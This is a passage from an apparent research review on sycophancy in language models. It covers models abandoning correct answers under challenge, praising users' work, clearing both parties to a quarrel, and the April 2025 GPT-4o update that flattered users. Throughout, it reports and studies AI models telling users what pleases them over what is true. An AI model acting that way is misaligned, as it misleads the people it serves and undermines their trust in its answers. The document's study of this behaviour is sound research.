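Most early tests counted only how often models abandoned right answers, which makes any change of answer look like sycophancy. Studies that also count changes to wrong answers have mixed results. *TRUTH DECAY* (2025) reports that wrong answers changed up to 50 per cent of the time by the fourth turn of a conversation, against about 10 per cent for right ones. But the two small models that Aamir and Bin Adil tested abandoned more than 40 per cent of their right answers when challenged and corrected only about 13 per cent of their wrong ones. *Not One Belief* (2026) similarly finds that empty challenges make models abandon right answers but don't lead them to correct wrong ones.

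Part of this disagreement comes from how changed answers are counted. Changing a right answer always makes it wrong, but changing a wrong answer may only produce another wrong one. A model that picked at random from the remaining options of a four-option question would correct a third of the wrong answers it changed. Aamir and Bin Adil used open trivia questions, which have no options to pick from, so a model that doesn't know the answer will seldom guess it.

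The length of the reply matters too. When Lee limited Qwen3 4B to 96 tokens (word fragments), it abandoned 8.4 per cent of its right answers and repaired 12.3 per cent of its wrong ones, and its accuracy fell by 1.3 points. With 1,024 tokens on the same questions, it abandoned 13.6 per cent, repaired 43.2 per cent and gained 5.7 points. If $a$ is the accuracy before the challenge, $k$ the share of right answers abandoned and $c$ the share of wrong answers repaired, then accuracy changes by

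$$(1-a)c - ak,$$

which is positive when $a$ is below $c/(c+k)$. For Qwen3 4B with long replies the threshold is 76 per cent, and its accuracy was 66. The rates in Aamir and Bin Adil's study put the threshold near 24 per cent, so challenges would help only a model that was wrong about three times in four.

Some models check their answers when challenged, if they have room to write. Huang and Zhang gave six models arithmetic problems with known answers. Without a challenge, Sonnet 4.6 wrote out calculations in 15 per cent of its replies. Under most of the user's civil objections, whether or not they stated an opposing answer, that rose to between 70 and 91 per cent, and at least 84 per cent of the replies with calculations ended on the right answer. A mild challenge overturned its wrong answers more often than its right ones, by 65 percentage points. Here the new answer comes from the model's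 own arithmetic, and the user does little more than prompt it to recalculate.

Haiku 4.5 behaved quite differently when a fairly confident user gave the opposite answer. When it replied without written work, it switched 98 per cent of the time, and it abandoned right answers more often than wrong ones. Measured by flip rate, both models would appear to change their minds under pressure.

Making models firmer tends to reduce these repairs too. Lee found an internal adjustment to Qwen3 4B that cut abandoned right answers from 6.1 per cent to zero when the model had to answer at once, but it also cut repairs from 13.8 to 1.5 per cent. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad set 1,000 weights that supported sycophancy to zero in each of two open models, which also made the models less willing to accept corrections from reliable sources. In Llama, the change weakened the effect of naming a wrong answer by about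 a third, but weakened the effect of merely doubting a right answer by only a tenth. Qwen showed no such difference. The Llama result fits Chen and colleagues' finding that the model has partly separate attention heads for the two kinds of pressure.

### Apologies without reasons

OLMo 2 conceded in four replies out of five but usually kept its answer. Approval and imitation can each explain this, while evidence and rechecking can't. When Lee made the model answer immediately, by starting its reply with "The answer is (", it never changed an answer. When it could write freely, it apologised first and sometimes changed its answer. The apology may be part of the cause, since a text that begins by admitting an error most naturally goes on to a different answer. It can't be the only cause, because Qwen3 4B changed some answers even without room to apologise.

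The timing of the habit in training also favours imitation as its source. Yao and colleagues found giving way largely missing from base models, but it is already present after supervised fine-tuning, before any rater has compared the model's answers. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026), by contrast, reports it already in the base models of most of 29 open model families, with later training raising or lowering it. In both studies the habit can arise before preference ratings are used, so approval may strengthen it without having created it.

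### Approval against belief

Suppose a model says that China grows the most rice, then switches to India when the user asks "Are you sure?" The model isn't repeating the user's belief, and it is probably not predicting a labeler's belief either, because a labeler who knows the answer is China would still think so after a stranger's objection. But she might prefer a gracious concession to a flat refusal, and then a model that predicts her approval would give way while one that predicts her belief would not. On questions where she is unsure, the objection might change her mind, and then both models would concede.

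Predicting the user's approval therefore explains this behavior better than predicting the user's beliefs, but a model's giving way to "Are you sure?" doesn't prove that explanation. The experiments with private graders and reliable sources suggest that much of the change in answers comes from the model treating what the user says as evidence and updating badly, though the strongest of these experiments involve users who name an answer. In the tests described so far, users who doubt an answer also seem to want it changed, so both explanations predict that the model will give way. A better test would involve a user who doubts an answer but hopes it is true. Suppose a patient hears that a mole is harmless and asks "Are you sure?", plainly wanting the answer to be yes. A model that predicts approval should reassure her, while one that treats her question as evidence should become less confident.

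## Advice and feedback that please the user where no fact is in dispute

Unlike whether a mole is harmless, the quality of a poem or who is right in a quarrel may have no true answer. A model then has little to go on except what somebody thinks or would like to hear. These can differ, as they did for the student with the weak essay, so requests for feedback and personal advice are a good way to test whether a model predicts what people believe or what they will approve of.

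### Feedback on the user's own work

Sharma and colleagues tested feedback on arguments, solutions to mathematics problems, and poems. They asked models for comments first without any hint of the user's opinion, and then with a sentence saying that the user really liked the text, really disliked it, had written it, or had not written it. GPT-4 judged the new comments more positive than the first ones when the user liked or had written the text, and less positive when the user disliked it.

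*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) repeated the test on OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. Leaving out ties, the comments were warmer than the neutral ones 94.7 per cent of the time after "I really like", 79.5 per cent after "I wrote", 45.6 per cent after "I did not write" and 2.2 per cent after "I really dislike". If a sentence had no effect, the comments would be warmer about 50 per cent of the time, so saying "I did not write" made little difference, while saying "I really dislike" almost always brought harsher comments.

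"I wrote" is the most informative of these sentences because it shows that the user has a stake in the poem without giving her opinion of it. When a user says she really likes a poem, a model that repeats her opinion gives the same praise as one that tries to please her. Extra warmth toward an author therefore looks more like the model predicting what she will approve of, although it could also have learned that authors usually think well of their own work. The prompt "I wrote this and I think it's bad" would separate the two explanations, but neither study included it.

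### Protecting the user's face

*ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for social sycophancy. It defines sycophancy as protecting the user's face too much. Face is the sociologist Erving Goffman's term for the image of themselves that people want to keep up in front of others. A listener can protect someone's face by affirming it, for example by saying that he handled an argument well, or by not challenging it, for example by not mentioning that his plan rests on a guess. Agreeing with a factual mistake can also protect face too much, but the benchmark measures four behaviours that don't require one.

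| Measure | What counts as sycophantic | Models | People |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Validation | Comforting the user or endorsing the user's feelings and perspective | 72% | 22% |
| Indirectness | Hedging or making vague suggestions instead of giving clear guidance | 84% | 21% |
| Framing | Accepting the user's premise without questioning it | 88% | 60% |
| Moral | Telling both parties to the same conflict that they are not at fault | 48% | Not measured |

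The first three rows come from 3,027 requests for advice, which 11 models from 2024 and 2025 answered and which people had answered earlier. GPT-4o marked whether each answer showed the behaviour. A model's score on a set of prompts $P$ is

$$S = \frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{p \in P} \left( s_{\text{model}}(p) - s_{\text{human}}(p) \right),$$

where $s(p)$ is 1 if the answer to prompt $p$ shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. A score of zero means that the model protects face as often as people do. For validation, the average score was $0.72 - 0.22 = 0.50$.

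People asking for advice often need comfort, so Cheng and colleagues also used cases where comfort is harder to justify. On the Reddit forum Am I the Asshole, people describe a conflict and readers decide whether the writer was at fault. The researchers took 2,000 posts where readers had blamed the writer. Across these posts and the advice requests, models protected the user's face 45 percentage points more often than people did. Gemini 1.5 Flash was the exception. On the forum posts, it validated writers about as often as people did and accepted their framing less often.

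The forum's verdicts reflect one online community with largely American norms, so a model that disagrees with them might be applying different moral standards rather than flattering the user. To allow for this, the researchers took 1,591 posts whose writers had been judged not at fault by the forum's readers, and had GPT-4o rewrite each post from the other party's point of view. Each model then judged the two versions separately and could answer only "at fault" or "not at fault". In one pair, a daughter refuses to help her mother, who has called her young and stupid. Gemini cleared the daughter and blamed the mother, while GPT-4o cleared both. Across all models and pairs, both parties were cleared 48 per cent of the time. The rate was 15 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash and 68 per cent for Llama 3 8B.

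Newer models behave similarly, and the rate also depends on where people use them. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, gave four current models a sample of the posts and pairs through the programming interface that developers use and on the companies' chat websites. Averaged over the four measures, the share of sycophantic answers rose from 63.6 per cent through the interface to 81.6 per cent on the website for ChatGPT-5.3, and from 45.4 to 63.8 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was less sycophantic on the website for the conflict pairs, clearing both parties 43.0 per cent of the time there and 82.3 per cent through the interface. Klem and Peters suggest that companies' instructions to their chat products may explain the usual increase, but their design can't confirm this. If they are right, some of the flattery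 comes from a product decision about tone and has little to do with how well the model predicts anybody.

### Clearing both parties to a quarrel

If a rater is sure that exactly one of the two parties is at fault, and she gives a probability $m$ to the mother being at fault, she must give $1-m$ to the daughter. These can't both be below one half, so a model that predicts the rater's belief must blame one of them. A model that predicts approval can tell each of them that she was in the right, because its two answers go to different people and each would like to hear that.

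The argument weakens if the rater thinks it's possible that nobody is at fault. Suppose she gives a probability of 0.4 that the mother is at fault, 0.25 that the daughter is and 0.35 that neither is. Her best guess about each woman considered alone is "not at fault", so a model that predicts her belief clears both. The forum has a separate verdict for conflicts in which nobody is to blame, but the test didn't offer it, which may account for some of the 48 per cent.

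Raters also see one conversation at a time. A credulous rater might believe whichever of the mother and daughter is telling the story, and a model that predicted this rater's beliefs would clear both without flattering either. That would be the human simulator's mistake, since the labeler is wrong because she sees only part of what happened. The posts whose writers the readers blamed are evidence against this explanation, because those writers also told only their own side. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that models still cleared such writers in 51 per cent of cases. A model that predicted the beliefs of readers like these would have blamed the writers, although the crowd-workers who rate answers for a company may be easier to persuade.

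The pairs don't rule out a model that predicts each *user's* belief, because the mother and the daughter may each think she is right. To test for such a model, researchers need users who think they were wrong, such as the one who confesses to treating a friend badly. The model would agree that they were wrong. People who post on the forum are at least unsure whether they were at fault, since that is what they ask. But the benchmark's totals combine posters who almost think they were at fault with those who only want to hear that they weren't.

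### Agreement, praise and guesses about what the user wants

The tests so far examine only answers. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, examined models' internal states to find out whether agreeing with a user's mistake and praising the user come from the same process. They used simple sums and facts that the model answers correctly on its own. In each example the user makes a right or wrong claim, and the reply may or may not contain praise. For instance, a user says that 18 − 12 is 5, and the reply calls the user brilliant and repeats the 5. For each behaviour, the researchers averaged the model's internal states separately over examples that did and didn't show it. The difference between the two averages gives a direction in the space of internal states.

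In the early layers, the directions for agreeing with a wrong claim and agreeing with a right one were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). By layer 25 the similarity had fallen to about 0.07. The praise direction was nearly unrelated to both across the layers. Adding the praise direction to the model's internal state while it wrote made it praise users more but hardly changed how often it agreed with them. Adding the direction for agreeing with wrong claims made the model agree with them more often and left praise and agreement with right claims almost unchanged. The pattern held across several model families.

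The separation between praise and agreement is not very surprising, because the researchers added the praise themselves and its wording is distinctive. The separation between agreement with right claims and agreement with wrong ones is more interesting. In both cases the reply simply repeats the user's claim, yet the model's internal state differs depending on whether the claim is right. This is closer to latent knowledge than anything in the earlier experiments on stated opinions, but the examples were constructed, and the questions were easy enough that the model almost never agreed with a wrong claim unprompted.

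A method that reduces one sycophantic behaviour may barely change another. *ELEPHANT* includes a version of Llama 70B that other researchers had adjusted to be more truthful. The adjustment cut the model's excess validation on advice requests from 56 points to 18, but the model still found both parties not at fault in 62 per cent of the conflict pairs, compared with 67 per cent before.

Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, studied what models infer about a user's wishes by asking them for the three most likely descriptions of the person behind a prompt. For requests for personal advice and accounts of conflicts, the most common two-word phrase was "seeking validation". It appeared in 28 per cent of GPT-4o's outputs for the forum posts and 27 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. For ordinary chats, the most common phrases were mostly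 about creative writing.

One of GPT-4o's descriptions concerns a user who ignores reserved parking signs at supermarkets. GPT-4o gives a 0.3 probability that he knows he may be in the wrong but wants reassurance. The model has separate estimates of what he believes and what he would like to hear. It would tell him he is probably at fault if it answered based on his belief, but comfort him if it answered based on what he wants to hear.

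The assumptions a model reports about a user may not be what shapes its answers, so Cheng and colleagues looked for the same assumptions in the internal states of two Llama models. They had models score thousands of prompts on nine assumptions, including how far the user was seeking validation, emotional support or information. They trained probes, simple formulas that predict these scores from a model's internal state as it reads the prompt. Each probe gives a direction in the internal state, which they added or subtracted while the model wrote. Strengthening the assumptions that the user wanted support or validation made answers more validating, and weakening them made answers less so.

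This is some of the best evidence that social sycophancy depends on an estimate of what the user wants. Probes trained on sycophancy itself also controlled it, but at worst they cut a general score of answer quality by more than half, whereas the assumption probes cut it by about a tenth. Still, a direction may capture something that accompanies an assumption rather than the assumption itself. Strengthening one of the nine directions, for the assumption that the user wanted objectivity, unexpectedly made answers more evasive. The assumption probes also had little effect on agreement with factual mistakes, which fits the separation Vennemeyer and colleagues found.

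### Whether users approve of it

A model could misjudge what users want. Cheng and colleagues report that people want different things from an AI than from another person. They showed crowd-workers 48 statements that hint at a wish for reassurance. When workers considered these as messages to a person, 94 per cent of their answers were that the writer wanted reassurance or empathy rather than information. When workers imagined putting the same statements to an AI, the figure was 58 per cent. For forum posts it fell from 68 to 54 per cent. The two groups answered slightly different questions, one about what the asker was seeking and the other about what they would expect to receive. But in a second task, annotators who judged what the writer of each message intended also inferred a greater wish for information when the message was addressed to an AI. Models may have learned from conversations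 between people to offer more comfort than their users want.

However, people's stated expectations are a weak guide to what they rate highly. Naveed and Fain made four versions of GPT-5.4-mini by changing its instructions. The objective version put accuracy and independent judgement ahead of agreement while remaining respectful. The mild sycophant looked for reasons why the user might be right and criticised gently, and the strong sycophant agreed even when that meant being inaccurate. The baseline received no special instructions. In the first study, 200 Americans each discussed three policy questions with one version and then rated it on five-point scales. The questions covered social media moderation, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. Naveed and Fain also ran all four versions through existing tests, including one in which a simulated user argues repeatedly for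 a wrong answer.

| Version | Accuracy after repeated pressure | Clears both parties | Respect rating, relative to objective | Satisfaction rating, relative to objective |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Objective | 81.9% | 19.4% | – | – |
| Baseline | 59.6% | 24.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Mild sycophant | 44.7% | 40.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Strong sycophant | 8.7% | 62.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

People rated the objective version lower than every other version for respect and satisfaction, and lower than the baseline for trust. But making the assistant more sycophantic than the baseline did not significantly change its ratings in either sycophantic version. The strong sycophant was also far less accurate under pressure and cleared both parties more than twice as often.

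Approval rises with sycophancy and then levels off, and sycophancy beyond that point predicts approval badly. GPT-5.4-mini's ordinary behaviour is already at that point. We would expect this if training on ratings had made the model only as agreeable as raters reward, but the study can't show that it did.

Several features of the study limit these conclusions. The accuracy scores and the ratings come from different tasks, so nobody knowingly chose a less accurate assistant. About 50 people used each version, and the baseline already averaged 4.41 out of 5 for satisfaction, so the study could easily have missed a small gain from extra flattery. The instructions changed how warm the assistant was as well as how much it agreed, so people may have disliked the objective version's manner more than its disagreement.

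In the second study, 198 people each drafted two complaint emails, one about a wrong delivery and one about noisy neighbours, and revised them with feedback from one version of the assistant. Those who used the objective version added about 15 words on average, and those who used the baseline added about 9. Another AI model graded the drafts without being told which version had given the feedback. The quality of the final emails didn't differ significantly between versions, so the sycophantic versions' gentler criticism had no measurable effect on it.

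### Whether users believe the flattery

People may like flattery because they believe it. If a model tells a user that she did nothing wrong and she comes to think so, the model has given the answer she believes. Social sycophancy would then be a matter of predicting what the user believes.

Users do seem to believe flattering answers. Cheng, Lee and colleagues ran two experiments with 1,604 people. In one, participants imagined they had written a forum post and read an AI's answer that either cleared or blamed them. In the other, they discussed a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o instructed either to justify their conduct or to condemn it. People who talked to the flattering versions called them things like "objective" and "fair" about as often as people who talked to the critical ones.

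But much of this belief forms after the user reads the answer. Participants rated how right they had been on a seven-point scale. Those who imagined writing a post averaged about 5.3 after the flattering answer and 3.3 after the critical one, while those who discussed their own conflict averaged about 5.2 and 4.2. Because people's views moved towards whichever verdict they received, matching the user's later belief would do little to favour one verdict over the other. Predicting her rating would favour flattery, since in both experiments participants rated the flattering answers about 9 per cent higher for quality and were 13 per cent more willing to use the assistant again. The human simulator answers with what a person would conclude from the evidence, which doesn't include the simulator's own answer.

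The gap in ratings exaggerates how much people prefer flattery to honest advice, because the flattering assistant was compared with one that condemned the user. Some users also already hold the belief that the flattery confirms. In Naveed and Fain's policy discussions, participants recorded their opinions beforehand and changed them in about 37 per cent of discussions, with no significant difference between the four versions. An assistant that agreed with these participants was both repeating their beliefs and telling them what they liked to hear, so the objection holds in such cases.

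Approval also depends on whether users believe the praise, because people who notice flattery can stop trusting the assistant. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) analyses users' discussions of ChatGPT. In about 10 per cent of them, users welcomed its flattery or related behaviour, and in nearly as many they expressed serious concern. A smaller number of users described losing trust in ChatGPT, and some began to doubt their own work once they realised their confidence rested on flattery. To predict approval well, a model therefore has to estimate how much praise the user will believe. A poet who suspects her poem is weak might be pleased to hear that it is promising, but she would probably stop listening if the model called it a masterpiece.

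## Preference data and the GPT-4o update, where the user may also be the rater

A model that praises a weak poem may be predicting what the poet will approve of, but her approval affects training only if somebody records it. A flattering model trained on ratings from people outside the conversation has learned what those raters reward. If users do the rating, the model has learned from the people it flatters, and the contrast between a present user and an absent labeler largely disappears.

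### Who wrote the prompts and who chose the answers

Research on whether people's judgements encourage sycophancy often relies on hh-rlhf, a collection of comparisons that Anthropic gathered to train a chat assistant. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe how they collected it. Paid crowd-workers opened a chat window and asked for help with any task that involved only text. At each turn a worker saw two replies, chose the more helpful and honest one, and carried on the conversation from there. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons. The person who wrote the prompts therefore also judged the answers, and *Constitutional AI* (2022), a later Anthropic paper, describes the same arrangement. (In a separate collection, workers tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful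 reply. Sycophancy researchers mostly use the helpfulness comparisons.)

So the user and the rater were one person, though not a typical user. Anthropic paid workers to hold the conversations and suggested things to ask for, such as a summary of an article in exactly two bullet points. Someone making a request from a list has much less at stake than a poet asking about her own poem. Bai and colleagues also found, when they reviewed their most prolific workers, that about 20 people had supplied roughly 80 per cent of the data.

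Workers were told to judge as the user, by asking whether a reply was a reasonable attempt to "directly help me". The instructions also discouraged sycophancy. Workers were to check facts and never reward a falsehood, and one message suggested they ask the model why machine screws are important when cooking pasta, to teach it to contradict them. But Bai and colleagues didn't expect much fact-checking, and workers often preferred replies with web links that didn't work. Workers and Anthropic's researchers agreed on the better reply only about 63 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

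The resulting preference models scored replies, and on helpfulness data the difference between two replies' scores closely predicted how often these workers preferred one to the other. These models literally predict approval, and the assistant learns from their scores.

### What the comparisons reward

Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 pairs of replies from the helpfulness data and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's stated beliefs. They then fitted a formula for the probability that a worker preferred reply A to reply B:

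$$\Pr(A \text{ preferred}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}, \qquad s = \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i.$$

Here $\phi_i$ is 1 if reply A has more of feature $i$, −1 if reply B does and 0 if neither does, and $\alpha_i$ is the weight of that feature. The formula predicted 71.3 per cent of held-out choices correctly. A preference model with 52 billion parameters, trained on the same data, predicted about 72 per cent correctly, so the 23 features account for nearly all of the larger model's accuracy.

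No single feature changed the probability that a worker would choose a reply by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the strongest features, although an authoritative tone was stronger in some versions of the analysis. Truthfulness also raised the probability.

Suppose truthfulness and agreement with the user each have a weight of 0.2, so that either one alone raises a reply's chance of being preferred from 50 to 55 per cent. If the user is right, the same reply is truthful and agrees with the user, and workers prefer it $1/(1+e^{-0.4})$ of the time, or about 60 per cent. If the user is wrong, one reply is truthful and the other agrees, so the weights cancel and the choice depends on things like tone. With these invented weights, workers don't prefer agreement to truth, but their choices also don't teach a model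 to correct users who are wrong.

The formula has no term for whether the user was right. To add that information, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues had an AI grader mark whether the user's claims deserved agreement and score how agreeable each reply was, in a Meta study titled *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026). In hh-rlhf, workers chose the more agreeable reply in 35.5 per cent of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9 per cent, and the two replies were equally agreeable in the rest. That 10.6-point gap rose to 14.5 points when the user made a valid factual claim and fell to 3.4 when the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal one.

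Some of the reward for matching beliefs therefore comes from users who were right, and agreeing with them isn't sycophancy. But rewarding that agreement may still produce sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that a model trained mostly on valid claims can learn to associate reward with agreement itself, and then agree with invalid ones too.

### Adding a request for the truth

Sharma and colleagues then examined the preference model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2, which was itself trained partly on the same comparisons. They had an assistant write up to 32 replies to each prompt and kept the one the preference model scored highest. Choosing from more replies made the chosen reply *less* likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem, so the preference model didn't simply reward agreement.

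They also made what they call a "non-sycophantic" preference model, without further training, by inserting a short exchange before the conversation to be scored. In this exchange, the user asks for an honest answer that ignores her opinions or mistakes, and the assistant promises to give one. The replies this model scored highest were consistently less sycophantic than the unmodified model's top-scoring replies.

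The network could evidently favour truthful replies more than its ordinary scores did. This is a little like the SmartVault, where the predictor has registered more than the reporter's answers convey. But here, asking for the truth works because it changes what the user would approve of. It doesn't change who she thinks wrote the poem, so a network that scored replies by how well they matched her beliefs would score them the same. A network that predicts the choices of people who judge replies to their own requests would favour the truth once she asked for it.

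This evidence is limited because words like "honest" and "truthful" might have raised the scores of careful-sounding replies even if the preference model wasn't estimating what the user wanted. The experiment also tested only the preference model, which developers build to predict approval. An assistant trained on its scores might learn something cruder.

### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

Anthropic's workers only played the part of users, but OpenAI trained on the reactions of real users. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April and published two accounts of what happened.

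OpenAI's shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blames the model's "overly supportive but disingenuous" replies on too much attention to short-term feedback. The more technical *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company's reinforcement learning combines reward signals for correctness, helpfulness, safety, compliance with its published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like the answers. Developers decide how much weight each signal gets.

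The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers.

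Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose the main signal scores an honest reply at 0.8 and a flattering one at 0.6, while the thumbs signal scores them at 0.5 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal has weight $\lambda$ and the main signal $1-\lambda$, the totals are

$$\text{honest: } 0.8 - 0.3\lambda, \qquad \text{flattering: } 0.6 + 0.3\lambda.$$

The flattering reply scores higher than the honest one once $\lambda$ exceeds one third. At a weight of 0.3 the honest reply scores 0.71 against 0.69 for the flattering one, and at 0.4 it scores 0.68 against 0.72. Shapira and colleagues showed that strong optimisation can turn a small lead like this into a large change in behaviour, so a modest change in $\lambda$ could make a model noticeably more sycophantic.

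OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It released the changes together, so the episode doesn't show how much the thumbs signal contributed by itself. It also saw cases where memory of earlier conversations made the sycophancy worse. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later measured an effect like this in 14 models, including GPT-4o. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user before a question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average, while a profile of somebody else barely changed it.

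Before the launch, OpenAI's standard evaluations generally looked good. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of the evaluations that could affect a launch measured it. In an A/B test, which compares versions among a small share of users, people seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the positive signals from users and launched the update, a decision it later called wrong.

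The A/B test had little chance of catching the fault, because it relied on the same kind of judgement as the new reward signal. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, preferences between answers shown side by side, and patterns of use, among other things. If users approve of flattery, a model trained on their approval will also do well in a test of their approval. ARC's labeler has a similar difficulty with a faked camera feed, since she can't use her own judgement to catch errors that come from the feed. But nobody in the SmartVault example can see past the feed, whereas some of OpenAI's testers did notice that something was wrong. Within two days of the full release, the company agreed. Late on Sunday it changed the instructions that ChatGPT receives before every conversation, and on Monday it restored the earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

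With thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, the person who rates the answer also wrote the prompt, often about something that matters to her. Training a model on these ratings is therefore nearly the same as training it to please its user. The difference is that the ratings come from many people, so a new user gets the kind of answer that pleased earlier users who wrote similar messages.

A user who clicks thumbs-up on encouragement to quit her job may also feel differently a month later. OpenAI said it would change how it uses feedback to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. The user would still be the rater, but her considered opinion would count for more than her first reaction.

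A thumbs-up or thumbs-down records whether the user approved of an answer, but not why. A thumbs-down might mean that the user thinks the answer is false, dislikes its tone or didn't want to hear it. Thumbs data therefore makes the user the rater, but it also makes the model's target less like that of the human simulator, which reports what a person would believe.

### Raters who judge other people's conversations

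If the rater isn't the user, flattery earns a reward only when the rater approves of it. It should therefore earn less reward, since praise for the user's poem does nothing for the rater's self-esteem. When Sharma and colleagues tested whether people choose corrections over agreement with a misconception, they used raters who had not written the prompt and did not hold the misconception, and they expected this to make the feedback more reliable.

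Raters who weren't part of the conversation have weaknesses too. Bai and colleagues had workers review one another's conversations and found that agreement between author and reviewer was a poor indicator of a conversation's quality. Authors who raised difficult topics often got lower agreement scores because it was harder to tell which reply was better.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared three datasets that differ in who did the judging. Chatbot Arena is a public website where people put questions to two models and vote for the better answer. Community Alignment contains judgements from annotators in five countries and was designed for studying diverse values. The gap is the percentage of comparisons in which people chose the more agreeable reply minus the percentage in which they chose the less agreeable one.

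| Dataset | Who judged | Gap, all claims | Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| hh-rlhf | Paid workers acting as users | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Real users | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators from five countries | +1.5 | −2.3 |

Real users rewarded validation most when they made invalid claims about right and wrong or about their relationships. As claims became more consequential, the overall gap rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in hh-rlhf. These results fit the idea that people with something at stake reward agreement more than people paid to act as if they do. But the datasets differ in their prompts, models and instructions, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of being the user.

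An AI rater has no stake in the conversation, but it can still reward sycophancy if its instructions favour it. To test this, Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write grading rules for desirable qualities such as supportiveness and empathy. Although the request never mentioned sycophancy, the rules for social harmony favoured replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers trained a small Llama model for 1,000 steps with an AI judge that applied each set of rules, and did the same with rules that favoured the opposite quality. Over 20 qualities, inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9 per cent when the rules favoured the quality, 36.9 per cent when they favoured its opposite, and 37.9 per cent with a neutral judge.

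The effect is small, and the researchers had picked qualities likely to produce it. Qualities picked at random had effects in both directions. But the social harmony rules show how a judge's approval can differ from its beliefs even when the judge has no wish for flattery. A judge that follows them may recognise that the user is mistaken and still reward the reply that lets the mistake pass. An assistant that learns to satisfy this judge is predicting its approval, not necessarily what the judge or anyone else believes.

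### How much sycophancy comes before the ratings

Explanations based on raters assume that sycophancy first appears, or at least grows a lot, when developers train on ratings. Sharma and colleagues had already found evidence that it can appear earlier. Some forms of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but the model was sycophantic when that stage began, so they concluded that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning had probably contributed.

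Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, ran three tests of this on three model families whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. In the first, the model answers a question correctly and a simulated user then argues against the answer in four increasingly elaborate rebuttals. The second measures how often a model sides with the opinions of a user who describes herself, but doesn't repeat the questions with those opinions reversed, as a full opinion-flip test would. The third averages four measures of social sycophancy from *ELEPHANT*. The table gives the percentage of sycophantic answers.

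| Test | Model | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gives up right answers | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Sides with user's opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
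| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Social sycophancy | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

In all nine comparisons, the model's sycophancy score after supervised fine-tuning was at least 92 per cent of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points, and lowered it in four others.

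The 92 per cent figure somewhat understates the effect of preference training, because a model that sided with users and against them equally often would score 50 on the opinion test. Tülu 3 rose from 84.8 to 92.0, so preference training added 7.2 of its final 42 points above 50, or about a sixth. The earlier stages still contributed much more. The largest increase after supervised fine-tuning came from reinforcement learning that rewards answers a program can verify, rather than from preference training. This last stage raised OLMo 3's score on the opinion test by 11.7 points.

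Yang and colleagues also looked for sycophancy in the training data. They found a direction in each model's internal states that distinguished agreeing answers from disagreeing ones, and measured how strongly samples of the data activated it. Fine-tuning and preference data scored about the same per example, but the models saw 7 to 43 times as many fine-tuning examples as preference examples. In every model family, the four highest-scoring datasets were fine-tuning datasets.

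Counting examples may understate the influence of preference data, because preference training uses the contrast between the reply people chose and the one they rejected. The chosen replies scored higher on average in all three families. Yang and colleagues caution that a high score doesn't prove that a dataset caused the behaviour.

### Where the studies disagree

Yang and colleagues and Yao and colleagues both tracked open models through training, but their results conflict most on how base models respond to an objection. Yang's base models gave up right answers 59 to 78 per cent of the time, more often than the same models after fine-tuning. Yao's base models mostly kept their right answers, and every later version gave them up more often.

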